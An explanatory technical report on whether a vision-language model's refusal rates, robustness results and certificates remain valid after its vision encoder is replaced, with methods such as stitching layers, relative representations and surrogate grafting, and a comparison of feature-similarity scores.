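# Do safety evaluations still hold after a model's vision encoder is replaced?

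## What was evaluated and what a new vision encoder changes

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Most combine three networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, called features. A small network called the connector, or projector, converts those features into vectors that the language model can take as input. The language model then generates a text response.

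Developers evaluate the assembled system before release, for instance by counting how often it refuses harmful requests. Some later replace the vision encoder, perhaps with a newer one that reads documents better or with a version of the old one fine-tuned on images from their own field. The language model, which went through the safety training (training that makes a model refuse harmful requests), may be unchanged, but whether the old safety results still hold depends on what the evaluation measured and how much of the system the replacement changed.

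### From pixels to an answer

The parts are easiest to see in LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. It joins CLIP ViT-L/14, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, to the open chat model Vicuna. The encoder cuts a picture into square patches, 14 pixels a side, and outputs one vector per patch, so a picture 336 pixels wide and high gives 24 by 24, or 576, vectors. Each encoder has its own coordinate system for these vectors, so the two-hundredth number in one encoder's vectors has nothing to do with the two-hundredth in another's.

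The connector in LLaVA is a single matrix that multiplies each feature vector to produce a vector of the same length as the embeddings, the vectors that the language model uses to represent tokens (words or pieces of words). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, a later model with the same general design, puts the converted patch vectors into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, using both the image vectors and the question.

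Write x for the image, q for the question with any other text around it, g for the encoder, c for the connector and h for the language model. The whole system is then

f(x, q) = h(c(g(x)), q).

*SVIT* (2023), which trained LLaVA on a larger set of instructions, has the same nesting in its own notation. A recent overview, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), still presents this nesting as the minimal template for such models.

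The formula simplifies some newer designs. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of features into one token, which fits the formula well enough. But the model also takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes them through separate connectors, and adds the results to the internal vectors of the language model's first three layers. This is a variant of a technique called DeepStack, and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three independent implementations of it. The original adds features from higher-resolution crops of the picture, while Qwen3-VL adds features from other depths of the encoder. For a model like Qwen3-VL, c(g(x)) has to stand for several sets of features, so a replacement encoder that reproduced only the old one's final layer would still change what the language model receives.

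The parts are less independent than the diagram suggests, because the language model has adapted to the features of one particular encoder before anyone evaluates the system. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout training. They first trained the matrix alone on about 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images. The Qwen team also trained the connector first, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion.

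### What a test score is a score of

An evaluator submits an image x and a question q and reads the output f(x, q), so the test never measures h by itself. If g′ replaces g, the language model receives c(g′(x)) instead of c(g(x)). Keeping h unchanged guarantees the same behaviour only for images where those two inputs are equal. For all other images, someone has to measure the new model's behaviour.

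The largest study of how much the encoder matters measured capability. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used one fixed recipe to join each of 70 encoders to each of three small language models, then tested the 210 resulting models on 11 benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the language model, the average score ranged from 26.94 with the worst encoder to 54.97 with the best.

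Encoders with similar average scores can also differ widely on individual tests. Two of the encoders, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and a version of MetaCLIP 2, gave that language model almost identical averages, 43.08 and 43.07. But the MetaCLIP system scored 20.97 on reading text in images, against 10.77 for the DINOv2 system, and 76.26 against 89.85 on a test for imagined objects. Yang and colleagues retrained the connector and the language model for every encoder, so the differences in scores reflect both the encoder itself and what the language model learned from it. They did not run any refusal tests.

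An encoder's performance on its own also doesn't determine how well the combined system will do. In the same experiments, a standard test of encoders in isolation, which measures the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on their features, had a rank correlation of only 0.48 to 0.59 with the combined system's score. In the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), for example, the encoder DINOv3 excelled at pure vision tasks, but training converged slowly once the team connected it to a language model.

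### The configuration

If the score applies to f, the evaluation record has to specify f's configuration, which is the exact set of parts and settings that the evaluators tested. These are the encoder, connector, language model, input and output filters, prompts (including the hidden system prompt that a developer puts before the user's text), and preprocessing, which is how the software resizes, crops and rescales a picture before the encoder gets it.

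Numeric precision also belongs on the list. Developers often evaluate a model at full precision, then ship a copy that stores each weight in about four bits. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) examines whether such a copy refuses the same requests. In the three small chat models it covers, 8-bit copies barely changed the probabilities the models assigned to text, while a 4-bit format called MXFP4 degraded them most.

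Two audits from 2026 found that a model's scores change when only the setup around it changes. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent 401 text questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through both the public chat page and the API that programs use to call the model. (They call this a difference of "modality", which here does not mean images versus text.) The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on safety topics. They ran each question three times on each route with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 responses.

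On SafetyBench with search off, the chat page scored 85.9% and the API 88.5%. With search on, the chat page scored higher, at 84.4% against 80.6% for the API. On BBQ the chat page scored lower in both conditions, though by margins that chance could explain. Disagreement on individual questions matters more to someone relying on an old evaluation record. On SafetyBench without search, two API runs of the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time and two chat runs 8.2%, but an API run and a chat run disagreed 10.3% of the time. There were only six refusals, over four BBQ questions and mostly on one run out of three. Only one question drew a refusal by both routes. Six refusals are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a single run is not always enough to tell whether a given request gets refused.

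*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between API and chat versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using nine benchmarks. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and the largest single gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy. The researchers then tried to reproduce the chat behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API, but the average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. So the settings an outsider can see may not include everything that affects the scores.

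Both audits used text only, and neither replaced an encoder. Wang and colleagues also could not verify that the two routes led to the same weights, so part of what they measured may be a difference between models. Still, the shifts occurred under an unchanged model name. Replacing the encoder is a much larger intervention because it changes the weights that process every image, so we shouldn't assume that image results still hold afterward.

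### Four kinds of evaluation result

In an invented example, a company runs an assistant that answers questions about users' photographs. Before launch, its testers sent 500 borderline image requests, close to the edge of what company policy allows, and the assistant refused 470 of them. They also sent 1,000 severe-harm requests, such as a picture of laboratory equipment with a request for help making a weapon, and the assistant failed none. The company now wants to replace the vision encoder and has to decide which of the old results still count.

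Neither of these is a capability score, which is the fraction of questions about a set of images that a model answers correctly. That score can stay the same while refusals change. Encarnación and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures and counted them separately. They point out that a model that refuses on one run and answers on the next can get the same accuracy as one that always answers.

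A refusal rate has the same form, with a judge (a person or another model) in place of the answer key. The company's 470 out of 500 is a refusal rate of 94%. The rate depends on who judges and by what rule, since a judge that looks for refusals and one that looks for unsafe content can disagree about the same reply. It also doesn't show which requests were refused. After the swap, the assistant might answer 30 requests that it used to refuse and refuse the 30 that it used to answer. The rate would still be 94%, but there would be 60 flips, or items whose outcome differs before and after the swap. The 1,000 severe-harm requests need a stricter reading because even one flip among them is a failure.

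Robustness to altered images means that a model still behaves well when someone changes the picture. The change may be innocent, like compression or a bad crop, or adversarial, like a faint pattern that an attacker has computed to push the output in a chosen direction. Testers can try only a finite number of alterations, so a good result means that those attempts failed. Attackers often compute the pattern from the encoder's own weights, so images altered to attack the old encoder are a weak test of a new one, which may have vulnerabilities of its own that nobody has looked for yet.

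A formal certificate, unlike ordinary product certification, is a mathematical proof about one fixed function. A typical one states that for every picture x′ within a distance ε of x, the system's decision on x′ is the same as on x. It covers every alteration in that range, including those nobody tried, because the proof uses the actual weights. If the company replaces g with g′, the proof still holds for the old system but does not cover the new one. The company would need a new proof, or at least a proven limit on how far g′ can differ from g over the whole range.

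### Four kinds of swap

How much the company changes along with the encoder matters as much as the encoder itself. This report distinguishes four cases and refers to them by their numbers in the table.

| Swap | New encoder g′ | Connector | Language model | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drop-in | fine-tuned copy of the old one | unchanged | unchanged | h(c(g′(x)), q) |
| 2. Stitched | foreign | unchanged, behind a fitted stitching layer s | unchanged | h(c(s(g′(x))), q) |
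| 3. New connector | foreign | retrained on a task | unchanged | h(c′(g′(x)), q) |
| 4. New connector and language model | foreign | retrained | retrained | h′(c′(g′(x)), q) |

Swap 1 makes sense only because a fine-tuned copy starts from the old encoder's coordinate system and may not have drifted far from it. A foreign encoder, one trained separately, has its own coordinates and may well produce vectors of a different length. Even if the dimensions matched, connecting it directly would feed the language model noise. Swap 2 therefore adds a stitching layer, a simple map of the form s(z) = Az + b that translates new features into old ones. In swap 3 the developer trains a new connector until the combined system does well on some task, much as Liu and colleagues did in their first stage. Swap 4 corresponds to their second stage, in which the language model is trained as well.

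Teams that publish new models often do something like swap 4. *VisionPangu* (2026) took the encoder from a vision-language model, InternVL3-2B, fine-tuned it further, and joined it to a different language model through a new connector. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) took both the encoder and the connector from a Ministral model, attached them to its own language model, and then fine-tuned everything, including the encoder. Both projects built new models rather than updating an approved one, but they show how readily developers already reuse encoders across systems.

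As the formulas in the table show, a request without an image never passes through the encoder or the connector. Swaps 1, 2 and 3 also leave the language model h unchanged, so the system handles text-only requests as it did before, apart from the usual randomness between runs, provided the rest of the configuration stays fixed. Any text-only safety results the company holds therefore carry over. After swap 4 they don't, because h′ is a different language model. This argument does not cover the company's 1,500 image requests under any of the four swaps, because every one of them reached the language model through the old encoder.

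## Ways to connect a new encoder to an old language model

A language model that has adapted to one encoder cannot use another encoder's features directly. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, measured the effect of a similar swap in image classifiers by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Although both networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, the combined network misclassified more than 99% of the test images.

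Developers can connect a new vision encoder to an old language model in several ways. The methods differ in which weights stay frozen (unchanged by training), what the developer fits instead, what data they use, and how much this costs.

### Direct matching

The method that takes the least compute fits a stitching layer between the encoders' features without running the language model. The developer passes a set of images, called the alignment set, through both encoders and trains the layer to map each new feature vector as close as possible to the old one for the same image. Both encoders, the connector and the language model stay frozen, and the images need no labels.

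Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, call this direct matching and write it as a least-squares problem. Stack the old feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Z, and the new ones, in the same order, as the rows of Z′. The developer wants the matrix M that minimizes

‖Z′M − Z‖,

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The solution is

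M = Z′⁺Z,

where Z′⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z′, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when the matrix isn't square. If the columns of Z′ are linearly independent, it equals (Z′ᵀZ′)⁻¹Z′ᵀ. (M acts on rows, so the matrix A in s(z) = Az + b is M transposed. An extra column of ones in Z′ supplies the offset b.)

For example, suppose the old encoder gave three images the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the new encoder gives them (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (−2, 2). Then Z′ᵀZ′ has the rows (8, −4) and (−4, 8), and Z′ᵀZ has the rows (−2, −4) and (4, 2). Multiplying the inverse of the first matrix by the second gives M, with rows (0, −1/2) and (1/2, 0), which sends any new vector (a, b) to (b/2, −a/2). The new encoder had rotated every vector by a quarter turn and doubled its length. M reverses both changes, so (−2, 2) becomes (1, 1) again. For these three images, the connector receives the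 same features it did with the old encoder, so the system's behavior is unchanged.

Suppose a fourth image, from outside the alignment set, has old features (2, 0). If the new encoder followed the same pattern, it would output (0, 4), but suppose it outputs (0, 1) instead. The map turns that into (1/2, 0), a quarter of the length that the connector used to get. This error couldn't be predicted from the perfect fit on the first three images. If the map had included an offset b, a perfect fit would have been even weaker evidence, because an affine map in two dimensions has six free parameters and can carry any three points that don't lie on a line exactly onto any other three. The developer has to measure the error on images that weren't used to fit the map.

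The calculation still takes little compute at realistic sizes. If both encoders output vectors of 1,024 numbers, M has about a million entries, and one picture in LLaVA supplies 576 rows. Making the rows correspond between the two encoders is more trouble. An encoder with 16-pixel patches cuts the same picture into 21 by 21 pieces instead of 24 by 24, so the developer must first resample one grid to match the other, a step that Lenc and Vedaldi also mention.

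Csiszárik and colleagues also consider restricted maps, which have fewer ways to overfit the alignment set. One version allows only rotations and reflections. Its solution is M = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Z′ᵀZ. In the example above, this map would send (a, b) to (b, −a), which undoes the quarter turn but leaves every vector twice as long as it should be.

### Task loss matching

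The developer can instead fit the stitching layer to make the whole system answer well. For images x, questions q and desired answers y, the objective is to choose A and b so as to minimize the average of

L(h(c(s(g′(x))), q), y),

where L is a loss that grows as the answer gets worse. Everything except s stays frozen. But each training step has to run the language model and pass gradients back through it, so the method costs far more than a single matrix calculation. It also needs questions with answers. Csiszárik and colleagues used the receiving network's own outputs as the targets, and found that true labels led to the same main observations.

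I expect imitation targets to matter more for an approved system than they did in that experiment, because the true labels for photograph questions don't include the old assistant's refusals. The company in the earlier example could train the stitching layer to reproduce those refusals by including image requests that its old system refused. It would then need to test on different requests. If it trained only on ordinary photograph questions, refusals would have no direct effect on the loss. A low loss also doesn't mean that the mapped features equal the old ones, a problem that *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) examines.

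Training a new connector, as in swap 3, uses the same objective with c′(g′(x)) in place of c(s(g′(x))). When the connector is a single matrix W, as in LLaVA, the stitched system in swap 2 feeds the language model WAz + Wb. Like the output of a new matrix, this is an affine function of the new features z, but it always lies in the range of W, the set of vectors the old connector could produce. A new connector can produce vectors outside that set. The restriction in swap 2 gives only weak protection, because the old connector could produce many vectors that never came up in the old evaluation.

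### The first stitching experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted their stitching layers by minimizing the task loss on ImageNet training images. The receiving network was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier whose first guess was wrong on 43% of the test images. They replaced its early layers with those of three other networks in turn, one trained on ImageNet, one on a collection of scenes called Places, and one on both. Replacing only the first convolutional layer did not raise the error in any of the three cases. When they replaced all five convolutional layers, the error rose to 50% with the ImageNet network, 52% with the mixed one and 65% with the Places one.

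The last set of numbers is the most relevant to vision-language models, because they usually take their features from deep in the encoder. A replacement encoder trained on very different pictures is roughly comparable to the Places network.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) defined the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus the receiving network's. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points across several architectures, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. On ImageNet, they stitched ResNet-50 networks that had learned their features without labels to one trained with labels, and the penalty was at most 5 points.

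The penalty can also be negative, as when early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. To check that the stitching layer wasn't learning the task itself, Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained network with random weights, and the penalty was high, especially at deep layers. When they fine-tuned the whole receiving network instead, the score no longer reliably distinguished trained early layers from random ones. So in swap 4, where the language model is also trained, a good score afterwards is poor evidence that the new encoder resembles the old one.

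Csiszárik and colleagues compared direct matching and task loss matching on the same pairs of networks. They used pairs of ResNet-20s and pairs of a ten-layer network called Tiny-10, both on CIFAR-10, and pairs of Inception V1s that recognize 40 facial attributes on CelebA. The networks in each pair differed only in their starting weights. Task loss matching was close to perfect on most layers of ResNet-20. Its worst result there, just after the first convolutional layer, kept 80% of the receiving network's accuracy. Direct matching was considerably worse and collapsed on several layers, although it did fairly well on some middle layers of ResNet-20 and nearly everywhere on Tiny-10. Task loss matching was most stable when it started from the least-squares solution, so a developer has good reason to compute that first.

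Stitching may be harder for a chat assistant than these experiments suggest. All of the receiving networks were classifiers with a fixed list of answers, and most of the pairs shared an architecture. A penalty of zero, like an unchanged refusal rate, can also hide flips in individual answers.

### Describing images by their similarity to anchors

It's possible to avoid fitting a map between the two encoders altogether. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a fixed set of anchor images a₁, …, aₖ and replace each feature vector by its similarities to the anchors:

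r(x) = (cos(g(x), g(a₁)), …, cos(g(x), g(aₖ))).

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them. In the worked example, suppose the first two images are the anchors. The third image's old features, (1, 1), have a cosine of 1/√2, about 0.71, with each anchor's old features. Its new features, (−2, 2), have the same cosine with the anchors' new features, (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The third image's description is therefore (0.71, 0.71) under both encoders, and calculating it doesn't require M.

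Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all the features does not change the cosines, but shifting the features does. If the new encoder also added 3 to every first coordinate, the three vectors would become (3, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the third image's description would change to (0.87, 0.45). Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalization layers common in neural networks to keep features roughly centred.

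Cosines also discard length. The fourth image has old features (2, 0) and new features (0, 1), but its description is (1, 0) with both encoders, so the difference between them disappears. Discarding length helps if it was noise, but loses information if the old connector used it.

The main obstacle for an approved system is that the connector must be trained on similarities, r(x), whereas an ordinary connector is trained on g(x). The developer therefore has to train a new connector on r(x) once before later encoders can replace each other without further fitting. Each later swap then requires one pass of the anchor images through the new encoder. The encoders can have different vector lengths, since r(x) always has k entries.

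Without any fitting, though, the accuracy loss on images was large. Moschella and colleagues took four pretrained image encoders and trained a classifier on the relative representations of each. On ImageNet, the classifiers' F1 scores (a measure that combines missed and false detections) were between 72.6 and 81.9 with their own encoder, but between 30.8 and 62.2 with a different one. The losses were mostly smaller on a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, where one classifier's score fell from 91.9 with its own encoder to 84.3 with a smaller one of the same type.

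*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) still treats relative representations as the foundational method for connecting independently trained models without further training. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) changes the two parts that define the method, the anchors and the similarity function.

### Training the new encoder to fit the old system

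A developer who is training the new encoder anyway can use the old encoder's features in that training. The need to make new features compatible with old ones first came up in image search. A company that stores feature vectors for a billion photographs doesn't want to recompute them all whenever it improves its encoder, so it needs new vectors that it can compare directly with the old ones.

In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained an old face recognition encoder on half of the people in a dataset of 1.7 million celebrity pictures and a new one on everyone in it. They then tested whether the system could match a face encoded by the new encoder to the same face encoded by the old one, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The system accepted 77.86% of the true pairs when the old encoder processed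 both faces, but none when an independently trained new encoder processed one of them.

The obvious remedy is to penalize the squared distance between new and old features during training:

L(g′) + λ · ½ Σ ‖g′(x) − g(x)‖²,

where L(g′) is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This barely worked, with 3.10% of true pairs accepted. Shen and colleagues suggest that the penalty may be too local and restrictive, but they don't test that explanation.

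Their own method uses the old classifier instead of the old features. Let k be the classifier trained together with the old encoder, now frozen, and k′ the new one. The new encoder minimizes

L(k′(g′(x)), y) + λ L(k(g′(x)), y).

The second term, called the influence loss, rewards features that the old classifier can still use. Adding it raised the figure to 80.25%, higher than the old encoder scored with its own stored vectors. Recomputing every stored vector with an independently trained encoder would have given 86.96%.

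The method takes more compute than stitching because it trains a whole encoder (Shen and colleagues used eight GPUs). According to *Neighborhood Consensus Contrastive Learning for Backward-Compatible Representation* (2021), it works only if the old classifier is available and the old and new training sets share classes. *BT²* (2022) adds that the influence loss can significantly reduce the new encoder's own accuracy, though in the original experiments accuracy fell by less than about three points. Compatibility failed (only 34.70% of true pairs matched) when Shen and colleagues put a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, on the new encoder's output. It also failed when the old and new networks were trained with quite different loss functions.

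In a vision-language model, the frozen connector and language model could play the role of the old classifier, though Shen and colleagues did not test this. Starting from a copy of the old encoder also makes the plain distance penalty more promising, because the distance starts at zero. Some adversarially fine-tuned encoders use this approach.

Strict backward compatibility requires every pair of images to do at least as well with the new encoder as with the old. Checking every pair is intractable for a large collection, so Shen and colleagues count the new encoder as compatible if overall accuracy goes up. The company can't replace individual checks with an average for its 1,000 severe-harm requests.

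### Training against a smaller language model

Training an encoder through a very large language model takes a lot of compute, even if the language model stays frozen. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) train the encoder through a smaller surrogate model and then move it to the large one. They call this move "grafting".

In Llama-70B, a language model with 80 layers, the predictions at each layer begin to converge steadily toward the final one around layer 40. The surrogate for Llama-70B therefore keeps the layers before that point and the last layer, and replaces the 39 in between with a single layer called a translator. The surrogate has 37 billion parameters.

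Training had two stages. The first trained the translator and a two-layer connector on about a million instructions, some with images and some without. The second froze the surrogate and fine-tuned a CLIP encoder and the connector on the image instructions. The encoder and connector were then attached to the full Llama-70B with no further training. This is a form of swap 3 in the earlier table.

The scores below are percentages, except for MM-Vet and LLaVA-Wild, which use graded answers. The last two columns show results obtained without the surrogate, for comparison.

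| Test | Encoder on surrogate | Same encoder on Llama-70B | Encoder trained through frozen Llama-70B | Llama-70B itself trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (imagined objects) | 86.3 | 87.0 | 82.7 | 84.8 |
| SEED-Bench | 65.9 | 65.4 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| MMBench | 63.1 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 71.8 |
| MM-Vet | 28.8 | 32.8 | 27.0 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-Wild | 54.3 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 67.5 |
| GQA | 56.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
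| VizWiz | 22.7 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 53.0 |

The grafted encoder clearly works, since it beats the encoder trained through the full frozen model on five of these seven tests. But moving from the surrogate to the full model changed the scores by between −4.6 points on GQA and +17.3 on VizWiz, so a developer can't predict the final system's results from the surrogate's. I also wouldn't rely on small differences in score, because another table by Yue and colleagues gives the grafted encoder 37.4 on MM-Vet instead of 32.8.

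The controls on Llama-3B are more informative about why grafting works. An encoder trained on a surrogate with intact early layers scored 70.4 on a yes-or-no version of POPE when tested on the surrogate, and 80.1 after grafting. When Yue and colleagues also trained the surrogate's early layers, the score on the surrogate rose to 84.4 but fell to 22.3 after grafting, because the encoder had adapted to early layers that the real model didn't have. When they instead removed most of the surrogate's early layers, the grafted model sometimes replied that there was no image.

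The surrogate stages for Llama-70B took 13.6 hours on 128 GPUs. Yue and colleagues advertise a saving of about 45%, but that figure is for a longer procedure, closer to swap 4, that also fine-tunes Llama-70B itself. That procedure took 19.2 hours in total, compared with 34.8 for the standard procedure without a surrogate. The shorter fine-tuning also disturbed the language model less. Its accuracy on MMLU, a text exam, was 82.6% before any image training, 82.5% after the surrogate procedure and 79.4% after the standard one.

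Yue and colleagues showed that an encoder can learn to work with a language model that wasn't used in its training. Llama-70B had never processed images before the graft, so there were no earlier image results to preserve, and they ran no refusal tests. Their results therefore don't show whether a language model would refuse the same image requests after its encoder is replaced.

### Alignment layers that stay in the finished system

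Researchers originally used stitching to compare networks, and discarded the stitched network afterwards. In *Improving the Performance of Compressed Transformers with Post-Hoc Embedding Alignment*, Rai, Dhaka and Awekar (2026) keep the added layer in the deployed model. They work on text rather than images, using small versions of BERT, a network that outputs one vector per token. The smallest has 4% of the original's parameters.

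The adapter is a network with one hidden layer of 1,280 units. For each token, it takes five of the compressed model's vectors, those for the token and its neighbours, and estimates the vector that the full BERT would have produced. In the first phase, both models stay frozen while the adapter trains to minimize its squared error on Wikipedia sentences, which takes 12 hours on one GPU. The second phase repeats this on text from the intended task. In the third, the adapter trains on the task together with a new output layer, and the compressed model either stays frozen or trains as well. The procedure is direct matching with a more flexible map, followed by task loss matching.

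When the compressed model was trained along with the adapter, the adapter improved every model on every task. On recognizing named entities, the smallest model went from 8% of full BERT's score to 59%. When the compressed model was frozen, results varied much more from task to task. DistilBERT, the largest of the four, reached 94% on named entities but only 7% on finding the answer to a question in a passage, where ordinary fine-tuning without the adapter reached 89%.

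Rai and colleagues also tried a plain linear map. For the two models derived from the full BERT, it did almost as well as an adapter that had a hidden layer and read one token at a time. For the two trained independently, the hidden layer added 18 and 21 points on named entities. They conclude that a linear map suffices when two models share a lineage and fails when they don't. This is consistent with a fine-tuned copy of an encoder being different from an unrelated encoder, but the independently trained models were also by far the smallest, so size could explain some of the gap. Csiszárik and colleagues also matched independently trained networks quite well with a single affine layer when the architectures were the same.

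### Choosing a method

A developer who mainly wants old evaluation results to remain valid should start with methods that try to match the old encoder's features, because they can then run both encoders on any image and measure the remaining difference. Methods that optimize a task score are better for improving capability, but they leave more behaviour to retest. The swap numbers are the ones used in the earlier table.

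| Method | Suitable swap | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 2 (stitched) | Images unlike the alignment set, and what the remaining feature errors do to answers |
| Task loss matching | 2, or 3 if the developer fits a new connector | Behaviour outside the training task, including refusals absent from it |
| Relative representations | 3 at first; later encoders need no fitting | Effects of discarding vector length, and images that the anchors describe poorly |
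| Training the encoder to fit the old system | 1 (drop-in), even for a new architecture if it succeeds | Individual images that got worse while the average improved |
| Training on a surrogate | 3, or as a head start for 4 | Anything that depends on the layers missing from the surrogate |
| Nonlinear alignment layer | 2, when a linear map leaves large errors | Tasks other than those tested, since success on one did not carry over to another |

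## What similarity scores and error bounds say about behaviour

A similarity score measures how closely a new encoder's features match the old one's, but a refusal depends on what the language model does with those features. A developer who has connected a new encoder would like a single number for how far the system has moved from the one that passed its evaluations. Similarity scores are candidates because they need only one pass of some images through each encoder, while repeating the company's 1,500 image requests means generating and judging 1,500 replies. Experiments on image classifiers show that feature similarity and behaviour can be only loosely connected, though a few theorems give conditions under which similarity does limit how much behaviour can change.

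### Four similarity scores

Stack the old features of n images as the rows of Z and the new ones as the rows of Z′, as for direct matching, and subtract each column's average. Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, is

CKA(Z, Z′) = ‖ZᵀZ′‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ · ‖Z′ᵀZ′‖).

CKA is close to 1 when images with similar features under the old encoder also have similar features under the new one, and 0 when the two sets of features are uncorrelated. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either set doesn't change it. In the earlier example, where the new encoder rotated three vectors by a quarter turn and doubled their length, CKA is exactly 1. If a developer relied on that score to swap the encoder without changing the connector, every vector reaching the connector would point in the wrong direction.

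A single bad image also has little effect on CKA. The example had a fourth image, whose features the fitted map shrank to a quarter of their old length. In a set of 1,000 images, with 333 copies of each of the first three and one of the fourth, CKA is 0.996. If the fourth image belonged to the company's severe-harm requests, where one flip is a failure, the score would not reveal the problem.

Procrustes distance measures what remains after the best rotation or reflection R:

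d(Z, Z′) = min ‖Z − Z′R‖² = ‖Z‖² + ‖Z′‖² − 2‖ZᵀZ′‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This distance ignores rotation but not length. For the first three images in the example it is 4/3, which is as large as the error from replacing every old vector with their average, even though halving the rotated vectors would have made the match perfect.

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and keeps only the question of which images lie closest together. If N(i) is the set of the k images nearest to image i under the old encoder, and N′(i) the same set under the new one, the overlap is

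(1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

An encoder can move an image a long way without changing its nearest neighbours. The overlap score also depends on k, the number of neighbours compared, and on which images are in the set. A set of holiday photographs contains no close neighbours for a photographed laboratory protocol, so a high overlap on that set would be weak evidence about how the new encoder represents the protocol.

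Held-out matching error is the only one of these scores that involves the map the developer will actually deploy. The developer fits the stitching layer s on the alignment set, then calculates on other images

E = Σ ‖s(g′(x)) − g(x)‖² / Σ ‖g(x) − ḡ‖²,

where ḡ is the average old feature vector. A perfect map gives 0, and always supplying the average gives 1. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use 1 − E, the R² familiar from regression, as their measure of representational similarity. E counts a feature direction by how much it varies, regardless of how much the language model relies on it. Suppose that one direction encodes whether a picture contains readable text, and that it accounts for 1% of the variance. A map that lost this direction entirely, and was perfect otherwise, would have an E of only 0.01.

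### Comparing a network with itself

The accuracy of a stitched network is also a similarity score, and it seems more directly related to behaviour than a formula applied to features. But a stitched network can be accurate for reasons other than similarity.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets to classify CIFAR-10 pictures and stitched together every ordered pair, joining each block of one network to each block of the other. They used task loss matching, which trains the stitching layer to make the combined network classify correctly. Accuracy was high whenever the sending layer came later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own, even if the two were far apart. They had expected a layer to stitch well only to its counterpart and perhaps its neighbours. One possible explanation was "hacking", in which the stitching layer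 learns to produce unrealistic features that still lead to the right answers. They compared the errors of these stitching layers with those of layers trained to match features directly, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to show whether hacking had occurred.

Balogh and Jelasity investigated the same suspicion more thoroughly in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights within each group. One of their tests stitches layers within a single network, which skips or repeats layers unless a layer is stitched to itself. Any reasonable score should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Their other test compares two separately trained networks and checks whether each layer is rated most similar to the layer in the same position in the other network.

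The table gives the percentage of correct identifications. PWCCA is a weighted average of correlations between matched directions in the two feature spaces. Direct matching appears twice because it can be scored by its remaining error or by the accuracy of the stitched network.

| Score | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
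|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.17 | 18.33 |
| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.50 | 8.33 |
| Direct matching, error | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |

Task loss matching ranked a layer as most similar to itself only 63.75% of the time in the ResNets and 24.17% in the transformers. Direct matching never made this mistake, and every stitching layer started from its solution, so the 30 epochs of task training must have introduced the failures.

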